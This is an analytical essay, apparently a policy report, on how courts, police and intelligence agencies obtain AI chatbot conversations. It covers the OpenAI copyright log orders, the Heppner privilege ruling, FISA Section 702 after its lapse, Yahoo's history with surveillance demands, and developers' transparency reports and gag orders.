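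Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample on November 7, 2025, and refused to reconsider on December 2. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) called this "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a US district court. Stein upheld Wang's decision on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that even chats containing none of the publishers' work could be relevant to OpenAI's defense that its copying was fair use. Wang had also found that users had enough protection because she had cut the volume from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, OpenAI would de-identify the logs, and a protective order limited their use.

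Stein reviewed Wang's decision only for clear errors and mistakes of law, according to the passage quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Another magistrate judge might have accepted OpenAI's search proposal, and Stein might have upheld that decision too.

In October 2026 OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the 20 million chats, as PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports. That is about one for every 830,000 chats. The figure supports OpenAI's complaint that almost everyone in the sample had nothing to do with the lawsuit. But OpenAI now also uses it to argue that copying is rare, so the chats without copying turned out to be useful evidence, as Wang and Stein had expected. OpenAI might have produced a similar count by running the search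 itself, but the publishers would have had to trust it.

In July 2026, news outlets suing OpenAI asked the court to punish it, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the Daily News who spoke of "hiding and destroying evidence". These are one side's accusations, but they show how a lawsuit can make deletion risky for the developer, because the other side may describe a chat erased on schedule as destroyed evidence. A company that expects to be sued therefore has a reason to keep more data than its users would like.

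In March 2026 Wang went further and ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* had reported in January that the publishers were also seeking chats that users had deleted. In early November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

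### De-identification and the protective order

OpenAI says it removes personal identifying information and other sensitive details, such as passwords, from the chats. If the sample included the conversation about the tax letter, the publishers' experts shouldn't see the user's name, address or tax number. But they might still read that the user is a small-town dentist who is getting divorced and has just sold a boat, and somebody from that town could work out who it was.

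De-identification also changes only the copy that OpenAI hands over. As long as OpenAI keeps the original chat, it can probably match the text to an account, as it did for the agents in Maine. An investigator with a de-identified conversation and a reverse prompt warrant could ask OpenAI to find the matching account.

The protective order limits who may see the logs and what they may do with them. OpenAI said only the Times' outside lawyers and their technical consultants would have access. The order should stop a Times reporter from searching the chats for a story, because the court can punish anyone who breaks it. But it can't prevent hacking, and each additional copy of the logs gives hackers another target.

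Protective orders also don't reliably keep material from prosecutors. In *Martindell v. ITT* (1979), the federal appeals court for New York held that the government must normally show something like a compelling need to get testimony that a witness gave under such an order. The appeals court for California, where OpenAI is based, ruled in 1995 that a grand jury subpoena overrides a protective order. But investigators would rarely need to challenge a protective order, because they can ask OpenAI for its own copy, which still has the user's name attached.

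### Evidence for one court, available to another

Suppose a user deleted a conversation on June 1, 2025, and the FBI got a warrant for the account on August 15. OpenAI would normally have erased the conversation by July 1, but it still had a copy because of the newspapers' lawsuit. The FBI had to meet the same legal standard as it would have without the lawsuit, but it could now get the deleted conversation too.

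OpenAI said that nobody could use the segregated data for "anything other than meeting legal obligations", but complying with a search warrant is also a legal obligation. OpenAI could object that it was holding the data only for the copyright case, but I doubt that a judge who had found probable cause would accept this as a reason to withhold evidence of a crime.

Prosecutors are likely to take such opportunities. In *United States v. Heppner*, Shaw (2026), a former federal prosecutor, writes that prosecutors "can and will seek and obtain" AI logs, just as they already do with search histories. Developers could reduce the problem by storing less data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont: "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data".

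A private lawsuit can also produce legal arguments that the government later uses. In his ruling on the 20 million logs, Stein emphasized that users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. Six weeks later, another judge in the same court cited that ruling in support of the prosecution in a criminal case.

### *United States v. Heppner*

That case concerned Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once a grand jury had subpoenaed him and he knew that prosecutors were targeting him, Heppner used Claude to write reports on his possible defense. Some of what he typed came from his lawyers, and he later shared the reports with them, but they had not told him to use Claude. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home in November 2025.

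The government got the documents from Heppner's home under a search warrant that his lawyers did not challenge. Anthropic handed over nothing, so the case is not evidence of how the company responds to government demands. The court had to decide whether prosecutors could read documents they already had, and it did not decide whether police need a warrant to get chats from a developer.

Heppner's lawyers relied on two protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between clients and their lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit or trial. In *Memorandum*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected both. Claude is not a lawyer, he wrote, and "that alone disposes of Heppner's claim of privilege". He held that the work product doctrine didn't apply either, because Heppner had prepared the reports on his own initiative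 and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

Rakoff also held that the chats were not confidential, citing Anthropic's privacy policy, though he could have ruled without it. In the February 2025 version, he wrote, Anthropic told users that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training and could disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". In his view, this put users on notice that Anthropic might disclose their data in connection with disputes or litigation even without a subpoena.

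Rakoff's account of the policy was incomplete. The law firm Paul Weiss points out that in that version, Anthropic had promised not to train on users' conversations unless its safety systems flagged them, the user reported them, or the user opted in. Rakoff seems to have relied on the government's description. Paul Weiss adds that many companies, including law firms, reserve a similar right to disclose data to the authorities. If such a clause destroyed confidentiality, many ordinary business services would be unsafe for private documents.

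An article in Lawfare similarly faults Rakoff for treating the privacy policy as decisive. Lawyers and companies can store privileged documents with a cloud provider without losing the privilege, as long as the provider takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential. The NDNY-FCBA, a bar association for the federal courts in northern New York, defended the ruling in *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*. As the title suggests, a chatbot differs from cloud storage because it answers back. That difference helps explain why talking to Claude might count as telling someone else, but not why the wording of the disclosure clause should matter so much.

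Stein and Rakoff both used exceptions in a developer's terms against the user. Stein pointed to OpenAI's exception for legal process when OpenAI tried to defend its users' deletions. Rakoff cited Anthropic's right to disclose chats, though there was no sign that Anthropic had disclosed Heppner's. A developer's lawyers have good reason to draft such exceptions broadly, because broad exceptions protect the company from claims that it broke its promise. But they also weaken the user's position in court, even if the company never uses them.

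Business contracts may offer stronger protection. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* notes that enterprise customers often get firm commitments on confidentiality, training and retention, and suggests that a court could treat those commitments differently, especially if a lawyer directed the work. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent.

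### Courts that protected AI chats

On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan ruled the other way in a civil case. Sohyon Warner was suing the company Gilbarco without a lawyer, and Gilbarco demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. In *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion for Sanctions* (2026), Patti rejected the demand as late and irrelevant, and held that the work product doctrine would protect the material anyway. Warner would have given up that protection only by disclosing the material to her opponent or in a way likely to reach her opponent. Patti described ChatGPT and similar software as "tools, not persons", even though people may be running them behind the scenes.

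Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell of Colorado agreed in *Morgan v. V2X*. In her *Order* (2026), she accepted that AI companies collect users' data for training and other purposes but denied that this ends "all expectations of privacy". She drew on *Warshak* and *Carpenter*, and thought the case for privacy was arguably stronger for chatbots than for email, because companies design them to invite candid disclosure. Yet she barred the plaintiff from putting the other side's confidential information into standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so she evidently did not trust the companies to keep it secret.

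A Texas business court then sided with the Michigan and Colorado rulings against *Heppner*, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The judge had privately reviewed the ChatGPT conversations in dispute.

These rulings offer only limited help to someone in Heppner's position. They concern work product in civil cases, where the federal rule expressly protects material prepared by a party as well as by the party's lawyer. They also depend on the chats being unlikely to reach an opponent. Dominguez Braswell thought disclosure to an opponent "highly unlikely" without "some legal process to compel it". In a criminal case, the opponent is the government, which can obtain such process, and developers' policies name the government as a possible recipient.

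*Chatrie*, decided four months after *Heppner*, gives users a stronger argument against Rakoff's reasoning about privacy, because the Supreme Court refused to treat opting in to Google's storage as giving up privacy. Privilege is a separate issue, because it can prevent the government from reading private documents even with a warrant, which is usually enough under the Fourth Amendment.

### A privilege for AI conversations

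Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the May 2025 preservation order by proposing an "AI privilege". He wrote that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Sam Altman raises privacy concerns over judge's order*, 2025).

The best argument for a legal privilege covering chatbot conversations is that people already consult chatbots much as they consult doctors. Someone who asks Claude about a drinking problem may need confidentiality as much as a patient does, and may have no doctor to ask. Courts can also create new privileges, as the Supreme Court did for psychotherapists in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), partly because patients would otherwise be afraid to speak openly.

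Ira Robbins opposed a privilege for AI conversations in *Against an AI Privilege*, which Rakoff cited in *Heppner*. He argued that existing privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can be disciplined for breaking them. A chatbot has no license that could be revoked. Lawmakers could impose comparable duties on its developer, but a duty of confidentiality would be hard to reconcile with training on chats or letting reviewers read them.

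A broad privilege would also keep a lot of evidence out of court, because conversations with a chatbot can cover almost anything. Courts interpret privileges narrowly because privileges hide relevant facts. Developers would benefit from a broad privilege too. If users' chats had been privileged, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument against giving the newspapers 20 million of them, including any that showed it had infringed copyright.

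A narrower rule could protect chats in which people seek medical or legal help, with exceptions for planning a crime. Courts would then have to decide which parts of a long conversation qualified, which would require someone to read it. Even a strong privilege probably wouldn't have prevented the May 2025 order, because parties to a lawsuit generally have to preserve relevant documents, including privileged ones.

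## National security orders

When police or newspapers seek chats through the ordinary courts, the public usually finds out eventually. US intelligence investigators work under separate laws and mostly in secret. The FBI can send a company a national security letter, which demands limited account records without a judge's approval. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), a special court can order surveillance of a particular person. Until June 2026, Section 702 of FISA also let agencies compel companies to hand over foreigners' communications without a court order for each target. Directives already issued under Section 702 remain in force.

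The special court is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose eleven federal judges normally hear only the government's side. The table below combines the statutes' rules with figures from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. "Americans" here means US citizens and permanent residents, wherever they are.

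| | National security letter | Individual FISA order | Section 702 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | A senior FBI official | A judge of the surveillance court | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence; the court approves the yearly program but not each target |
| Standard | Relevance to a counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigation | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the account | Reasonable belief that the target is a foreigner abroad, likely to have or communicate foreign intelligence of an approved kind |
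| What data | Name, address, length of service, billing-type records | Content and non-content data | Content and non-content data |
| Whose data | Anyone's | Anyone who meets the standard | Foreigners abroad, and whoever communicates with them |
| Secrecy | A gag order, if the FBI certifies that disclosure could do harm | The provider must protect the secrecy of the surveillance | The same |
| How a provider can object | Ask an ordinary federal court to cancel the letter or review the gag | Ask the surveillance court to change the order, or refuse and defend the refusal there | Petition the surveillance court, which has 30 days to decide a serious challenge |
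| Scale | 8,865 to 11,158 letters a year from 2023 to 2025 | 278 orders and 606 targets in 2025 | 349,823 targets in 2025 |

### Account details and individual orders

The FBI can use a national security letter to identify the person behind a pseudonymous account, but not to obtain the conversation. The statute for communications companies lists the customer's name, address, length of service and "toll billing records", a term from long-distance telephone billing. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2008 that the FBI can demand only these items or their online equivalents. ODNI uses the broader phrase "electronic communication transactional records", which may include login times, but the FBI and providers have disagreed about what it covers. Once the FBI has a name, it can send further letters to banks and credit bureaus under other statutes.

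An AI developer could object that the statute doesn't apply to it. The statute covers a "wire or electronic communication service provider" but doesn't mention remote computing services, the category that chatbots fit most easily. Winning that argument would do little to protect users, though, because a grand jury can subpoena the same details.

To read a particular person's chats, the government can seek an individual FISA order. As with a police warrant, the judge must find probable cause, but here it is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or works for one. A foreigner can meet this test without any link to a crime. Of the 606 targets in 2025, 49 were Americans. The court sometimes refuses applications, as in January 2025, when it rejected one from the FBI because the bureau hadn't shown that a foreign power or its agent was using each account or place it wanted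 to monitor.

FISA also lets the government demand business records, but for investigations begun since March 2020 this power generally covers only airlines and other carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental companies. AI developers are not on that list, so the FBI will normally use a national security letter or a subpoena to get account records in a new investigation. Older investigations can still use the broader version of the power. According to ODNI, three such orders in 2025 had a total of three targets and yielded 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, so orders aimed at a few targets can collect records on a great many people.

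### Section 702, step by step

Under Section 702, the court approves a program and the agencies choose the targets. Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write certifications describing the kinds of foreign intelligence they want to collect. The court has so far approved four subjects: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drug trade. The officials also submit rules for choosing targets, handling the collected data and searching it.

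The court reviews this package and can reject it. In February 2025, it turned down the first version of the drug certification because the National Security Agency (NSA) and CIA rules left out a stricter standard for information about Americans. It approved a corrected version two months later.

An analyst can then pick a target, such as an arms dealer in Dubai. The analyst must write down why the person seems to be a foreigner abroad who is likely to have or communicate an approved kind of intelligence. The analyst then selects an identifier the person uses, such as an email address. No judge reviews the choice beforehand, but Justice Department lawyers check the NSA's choices afterwards.

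A company becomes involved when the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send it a directive. The directive obliges the company to assist with collection while it remains in force, and the agencies can keep sending new identifiers, so one directive can cover many people. Because that assistance can be continuous, a developer might have to supply a target's chats as they come in. Deleting chats after 30 days, or after 72 hours in Gemini's case, would then do little to protect the target.

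The agencies store what they receive and can search it later, including by an American's name or email address. They don't need a warrant to search it, but they generally need a specific reason to expect foreign intelligence in the results. FBI staff must also write down a justification and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval. The FBI holds only part of the collection, which in 2025 covered roughly 10,600 targets, or about 3 percent of the total.

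The official number of FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) reports that for some time the FBI didn't count uses of a tool that let staff pick a person from a list of those in contact with a target and read that person's messages. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, thinks most of these uses would have complied with the rules, but concedes that there is no data to confirm this. The surveillance court reportedly held in 2026 that filtering messages this way counts as a search when staff do it to look for Americans. The fall is probably real, since the FBI tightened its rules over the same period, but its size is uncertain.

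People will rarely find out that the agencies have collected their data. If the government wants to use information derived from Section 702 against someone in a criminal case, it has to notify them. ODNI reports no such notices in 2023, 2024 or 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether this is because the information seldom reaches a courtroom or because prosecutors have a narrow view of what counts as "derived".

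### A German user and an American user

Suppose Lena, an engineer in Munich, uses a chatbot whose American developer has received a Section 702 directive. She asks the chatbot whether she may sell machine parts to a buyer in Iran. An NSA analyst who learns of the possible sale could decide that she is likely to have information about weapons programs and send the developer her email address. Nobody has to suspect Lena of a crime or of working for Iran. The developer would have to hand over the communications in her account, which might include her questions about a divorce.

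The analyst can't do this to Mark, even if Mark asks the chatbot the same thing. The government would need an individual FISA order or a criminal warrant to read his account. It also may not target Lena as a pretext for reading Mark's messages.

Mark's words can still be collected. An ordinary chatbot conversation has only one human in it, so collecting chats should expose fewer bystanders than collecting email does. This advantage is smaller when people use agents. If Lena asks an agent to sort out the order, it may open two years of correspondence with Mark and store it in the agent trace. If the FBI received Lena's data, its staff could search it for Mark's name without a warrant, provided they had the required justification and approval.

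Whether Section 702 allows the agencies to target someone depends on both citizenship and location. Mark still couldn't be targeted if he moved to Berlin, because he is a US citizen. Lena would gain protection if she spent a year in Ohio, because the agencies can target only people they reasonably believe to be abroad. In a relevant investigation, the FBI could use a national security letter to get either user's name and address, whichever country they were in.

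OpenAI's promise to release content only on "a valid warrant or equivalent" means something different for Mark and Lena. A judge would normally have reviewed Mark's case. For Lena, OpenAI would have to treat a directive as "equivalent" to a warrant, although no judge had considered her case. Anthropic's promise to require "valid legal process" avoids this problem because the phrase is broad enough to include a directive. Neither company could tell Lena about the disclosure. European courts have objected for years to this kind of surveillance of people like her.

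### After the repeal

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date, and it let the law lapse on June 12, 2026. Lawmakers had seemed close to a three-year extension with moderate reforms, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed — now what?* (2026). Then President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte was the pick.

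The repeal of FISA Section 702 didn't stop collection under it. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that under the transition rules, any "order, authorization, or directive" already issued stays in effect until it expires. The government can still ask the surveillance court to enforce a directive, and the court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying. Companies can still challenge directives and are still protected from lawsuits for complying. The court reportedly approved the current program for one year in March 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date as March 17, 2027.

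The position of a developer that had no directive on June 12 is less clear. The government could argue that the court's authorization is still in effect and allows directives to new providers. The developer could answer that the transition rules preserve existing directives but don't allow new ones. The question could matter more for AI companies than for older email providers, which have had many years to receive directives.

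If nothing changes by March 17, the government will generally need an individual order for each target. That would help Lena a good deal, because a judge would have to find probable cause that she was a foreign power or its agent, and an engineer with an Iranian customer isn't necessarily either. In June, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order could direct the agencies' own spying, but it probably couldn't force an American company to hand over chats, because the power to compel companies comes from Congress.

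Supporters want Congress to restore the law before then. They argue an interruption would put lives at risk. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702, and officials also credit it with helping stop an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024. Critics accept that it produces useful intelligence but object to warrantless searches for Americans.

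The annual defense bill is the most likely vehicle for renewing Section 702 because Congress nearly always passes it. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) reports that Republican senator Mike Rounds has described this as the plan. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act before Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, warning that afterwards "it's going to be a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden and other reformers oppose renewal without major changes, for much the same reason.

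*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that House and Senate negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702 as of November 18, and it still described the matter as open on December 4. Dozens of House members from both parties have since urged their leaders to keep Section 702 out of must-pass bills, according to Common Dreams' *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (2026).

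One House bill would extend the old law unchanged. A Senate bill would require a warrant for searches about Americans and narrow the definition of the companies that must comply. The warrant rule would help Mark but not Lena. The narrower definition might help both if it excluded the developer.

### Are AI developers covered?

The government can issue a Section 702 directive only to an "electronic communication service provider". The original definition included providers of the two types of service covered by the Stored Communications Act, electronic communication services and remote computing services. A chatbot developer probably provides at least a remote computing service. The definition also included any other "communication service provider" with access to communications in transit or in storage.

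An unnamed company refused to comply with directives, and the surveillance court ruled in 2022 that the company fell outside this definition. An appeals panel agreed in 2023. Congress responded in April 2024 by adding a much wider clause. It covers "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that carries or stores communications, or that may be used to do so. Congress exempted homes, restaurants, hotels and community facilities.

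According to CyberScoop, the change was reportedly meant to reach data centers, though its purpose has not been officially disclosed. The Biden administration said it would use the clause only for the type of business that had prompted it. The Trump administration has made no such promise, and Senator Mark Warner's proposal to write a clarification into law failed.

The 2024 clause makes it very hard for an AI developer to argue that it isn't covered. Even if a court decided that typing to a chatbot isn't communication, the developer would still have access to equipment that "may be" used for communications, because its servers can store emails and its agents handle real ones. A developer that rents its servers would have a slightly better argument, but the government could instead serve the directive on the company that owns them, which would also be covered.

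Even a covered developer could argue that a prompt isn't a communication the government may collect, and no public ruling from the surveillance court settles this.

Much less is known about what the government has done. No published document appears to confirm that OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI has received a Section 702 directive for users' chats. That is weak evidence that they haven't, because the law would stop them from disclosing a directive and lets them report secret demands only in broad ranges. Google has long reported FISA requests, but its totals don't show whether any concerned Gemini. The agencies are very likely interested in chatbots, given how many foreigners abroad use them and how much people tell them.

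### How far companies have resisted

Yahoo is the best-known example of a company that fought a national security order. In November 2007 the government served it with directives under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that preceded Section 702. Yahoo refused to comply, arguing that the directives violated its users' Fourth Amendment rights. The surveillance court ordered it to comply in April 2008. When Yahoo still didn't, the government asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 a day, and Yahoo began handing over data in May while it appealed.

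Yahoo lost the appeal that August. The panel accepted that Yahoo could defend its users' rights, which helped later challengers. But it held that the government doesn't need a warrant for foreign intelligence surveillance of foreign powers or their agents when it reasonably believes they are abroad. The panel also found the government's safeguards adequate.

The case also bears on the present lapse. The Protect America Act had expired in February 2008, before the surveillance court ruled. According to the Congressional Research Service, which does not name the provider, the court decided that it could still enforce directives issued earlier because the transition rules kept them in effect. The 2026 rules use similar language, so a company that stopped complying now would probably lose too. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a critic of Section 702, told Michigan Public that she expected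 the court to compel compliance quickly. Companies again risk fines of $250,000 a day, or about $91 million a year. A large AI developer could afford that for a while, but few boards would pay it to fight a case they expected to lose.

Yahoo got no public credit for its fight at the time because the court removed the company's name from the appeal ruling it published in 2009. Yahoo won permission to be identified only in 2013. Its reputation had already suffered that June, when the Guardian and the Washington Post published NSA slides leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. The slides described a program called PRISM, which collected data "directly from the servers" of nine companies, including Yahoo, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple.

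Apple said it had never heard of PRISM, and Google said it hadn't joined any program that gave the government direct access to its servers. The government then explained that PRISM was its internal system for handling data that companies provided under Section 702. On that account, the denials could be accurate and still mislead readers. The companies may well not have known the NSA's name for the system, and a company can send the NSA the contents of every account the agency lists without giving it direct access.

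A similar denial from an AI developer should be read just as closely, because a developer could truthfully say "We don't give governments direct access to our systems" while complying with hundreds of directives. A statement that it had received no national security demands of any kind would be much more informative, if the law allowed the developer to make one.

Yahoo's later conduct is the most troubling case. Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had built software in 2015 to scan all its customers' incoming emails for information US intelligence wanted. According to Reuters, executives decided not to fight the demand, partly because they thought they would lose. Yahoo's security team hadn't been told, and at first suspected hackers when it found the program. The company's security chief, Alex Stamos, left soon afterwards. Yahoo called the report misleading and said that the scanning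 it described didn't exist on its systems, which left open whether it had existed earlier.

The New York Times then reported that the surveillance court had issued an individual order, and that Yahoo had adapted an existing filter to look for a digital signature linked to a foreign terrorist group. The government doesn't seem to have published the order, so it's hard to judge how far the law allows such searches. If the reports are right, Yahoo, which had risked large fines to resist in 2008, agreed in 2015 to something more intrusive and hid it even from its own security staff.

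An AI developer would find such a demand technically easy to meet. Anthropic and its competitors already run automated filters over conversations to catch misuse, and adding a pattern to an existing filter takes far less work than building a new filter. The developer could object that the law doesn't permit a search of everyone's chats, and it might win. But it would have to make that argument in secret, without the support of its users or the press, and its users might never find out whether it had objected.

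## Transparency reports, gag orders and warrant canaries

Yahoo's customers found out about the email scanning only because somebody told Reuters. Users of AI chatbots mostly have to rely on transparency reports, in which developers publish their own counts of government demands, usually twice a year. US federal law doesn't generally require these reports, and no outside auditor appears to check them.

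The table below shows how many requests OpenAI and Anthropic received, and how many led them to disclose at least some data. It has no figures for OpenAI in the first half of 2025 or for Anthropic in the first half of 2024, although Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page lists a report for that period.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Led to disclosure | Content requests | Led to disclosure | Emergency requests | Led to disclosure |
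|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Jan–Jun 2024 | 29 | 18 (62%) | 8 | 6 (75%) | 0 | – |
| OpenAI, Jul–Dec 2024 | 57 | 43 (75%) | 13 | 10 (77%) | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, Jul–Dec 2025 | 224 | 146 (65%) | 75 | 62 (83%) | 10 | 1 |
| OpenAI, Jan–Jun 2026 | 620 | Not given | 146 | Not given | 28 | Not given |
| Anthropic, Jul–Dec 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Anthropic, Jan–Jun 2025 | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 | – |
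| Anthropic, Jul–Dec 2025 | 20 | 7 (35%) | 2 | 2 | 0 | – |

In two years, content requests to OpenAI rose 18-fold and non-content requests 21-fold. Pfefferkorn predicted in October 2025 that the Maine warrant would bring more requests, because investigators would learn what OpenAI could give them. The figures fit that prediction, but ChatGPT has also gained many users since early 2024, so it's hard to say how much of the increase came from the publicity.

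Government requests to AI developers are still rare. OpenAI received 309 in the second half of 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, or roughly one for every 2.6 million users. By comparison, Microsoft receives more than 50,000 law enforcement demands a year across its products.

The most recent figures are the least complete. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's transparency page gives the number of government requests but not the number of disclosures. In late November 2026, Anthropic's latest report on government requests still covered the second half of 2025, although the company had already published its count of banned accounts through June 2026.

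### What a disclosure rate means

OpenAI disclosed content in response to 83 percent of content requests in late 2025. That rate alone doesn't show how carefully the company checks requests, because it can't lawfully ignore a valid warrant. If the police sent only valid warrants for accounts OpenAI could find, the rate would be close to 100 percent however carefully its lawyers checked them. A company that checked requests carelessly could still have a low rate if it had already deleted the data.

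Microsoft's figures for business customers also don't show how often it resists requests. In the first half of 2025, Microsoft received 168 requests for these customers' data and disclosed something in 73 cases, or 43 percent. In the other 95, Microsoft rejected the request, the agency withdrew it or went to the customer, or there was no data. Microsoft reports these outcomes as one number, so its rejections can't be counted separately. OpenAI's disclosure rate for content and non-content requests together was 70 percent in late 2025. The gap doesn't show that Microsoft resists more, because police can often get a business's data from the business itself.

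Rates also vary with the kind of request. 9to5Mac's *Apple releases Transparency Report for first half of 2024* reports that Apple refused most US requests about push tokens, the identifiers that let an app send notifications to a specific phone. Google's overall rate would be a poor comparison for ChatGPT because it would combine Gemini with Gmail, Search and Google's other services.

The emergency figures are more revealing because the Stored Communications Act permits but doesn't require providers to disclose data in an emergency. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in late 2025 and disclosed data in one case, so it evidently doesn't hand over data to every officer who claims that someone is in danger. Ten is a small sample, though, and some officers may have come back with a warrant.

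### What the counts leave out

A single request can cover several accounts. OpenAI's 146 non-content disclosures in late 2025 covered 307 accounts, while the two content requests Anthropic received covered eight. Anthropic also received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts.

The difference can be much larger in national security cases. In the first half of 2025, Apple received between 500 and 999 FISA orders for content and provided data on between 75,500 and 75,999 accounts, an average of between 75 and 152 accounts per order. Even the number of accounts is a poor measure of how much the government received, since one account may hold a single question and another three years of conversations.

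OpenAI's reports define content requests as legal process "such as search warrants", which could include process weaker than a warrant. OpenAI could clarify whether it does by counting warrants separately, as the cloud company Oracle (2026) does.

OpenAI and Anthropic also don't explain why some requests led to no disclosure. OpenAI disclosed no data in response to 13 content requests in late 2025. It may have rejected them as too broad, failed to find a matching account, or found that the user had already deleted the chats. A few may still have been pending when the reporting period ended.

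Other companies disclose more about the demands they refuse. AT&T's *Transparency Report* counts the demands it rejected partly or completely. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, describes individual refusals. In one, a Norwegian police department asked for detailed reasons for the suspension of several accounts, and Automattic gave it no information. A few descriptions like this would reveal more about OpenAI's standards than its disclosure rate does.

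Some demands go to other companies. Anthropic sends agencies to its business customers, which keeps its own count of demands low, but an agency may still get the same conversations from the customer. If an agency asks Amazon for Claude prompts that Amazon has retained, the demand belongs in Amazon's totals, where readers couldn't tell that it involved Claude.

OpenAI's counts also leave out requests made in private lawsuits. OpenAI (2026) explains in its guidance on civil subpoenas that it handles those requests under a separate process. Its reports on government requests therefore don't include the 20 million conversations it had to produce for the newspapers.

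Transparency reports also leave out police referrals, because the developer makes them without being asked. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in those three months, or about 67 a month, while it received about 24 content requests a month in the first half of 2026. If both rates are typical, OpenAI now contacts the police about what users write more often than the police request that content with warrants. OpenAI has promised a half-yearly safety report from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to breaking down referrals in it.

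The largest number is for reports of child abuse. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that passes them to the police, and Anthropic sent 15,079. Both companies publish these figures but list them separately from government requests.

### Gag orders

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how often the law stops it from notifying users about a government request.

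In criminal cases, the Stored Communications Act lets a judge order a provider not to tell anyone about a warrant, subpoena or court order. The judge must have reason to believe that telling the user would lead to harm, such as endangering someone's life, letting a suspect flee or causing evidence to be destroyed. The Act sets no maximum length for these gag orders. Investigators often have good reason to seek a gag order. For example, if OpenAI had warned the suspect in the Maine investigation, the forums' administrator could have wiped the servers before the police arrived.

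Judges can issue gag orders routinely and leave them in place indefinitely. Microsoft sued the Justice Department over the practice in April 2016. In 18 months it had received 5,624 federal demands for customer data. Of these, 2,576 came with gag orders, and 1,752 of those orders had no end date. Microsoft argued that the gags violated its First Amendment right to speak to its customers, and its customers' Fourth Amendment right to know that the government had searched their data.

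In February 2017, a judge let Microsoft's free speech claim go ahead but dismissed its Fourth Amendment claim, because the company could not sue over its customers' rights. That October, the Justice Department told its prosecutors to justify each gag order individually and, except in unusual cases, to ask for no more than a year. Microsoft then dropped the lawsuit, so the court never decided whether indefinite gags are constitutional. The new policy didn't bind state prosecutors, and the department can change it.

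Gag orders accompanied 46 percent of the demands Microsoft described. If the same share applied to OpenAI's 75 content requests in late 2025, OpenAI would have been barred from warning the user in about 34 cases. The true share could be much higher or lower, and OpenAI could publish it without identifying anyone.

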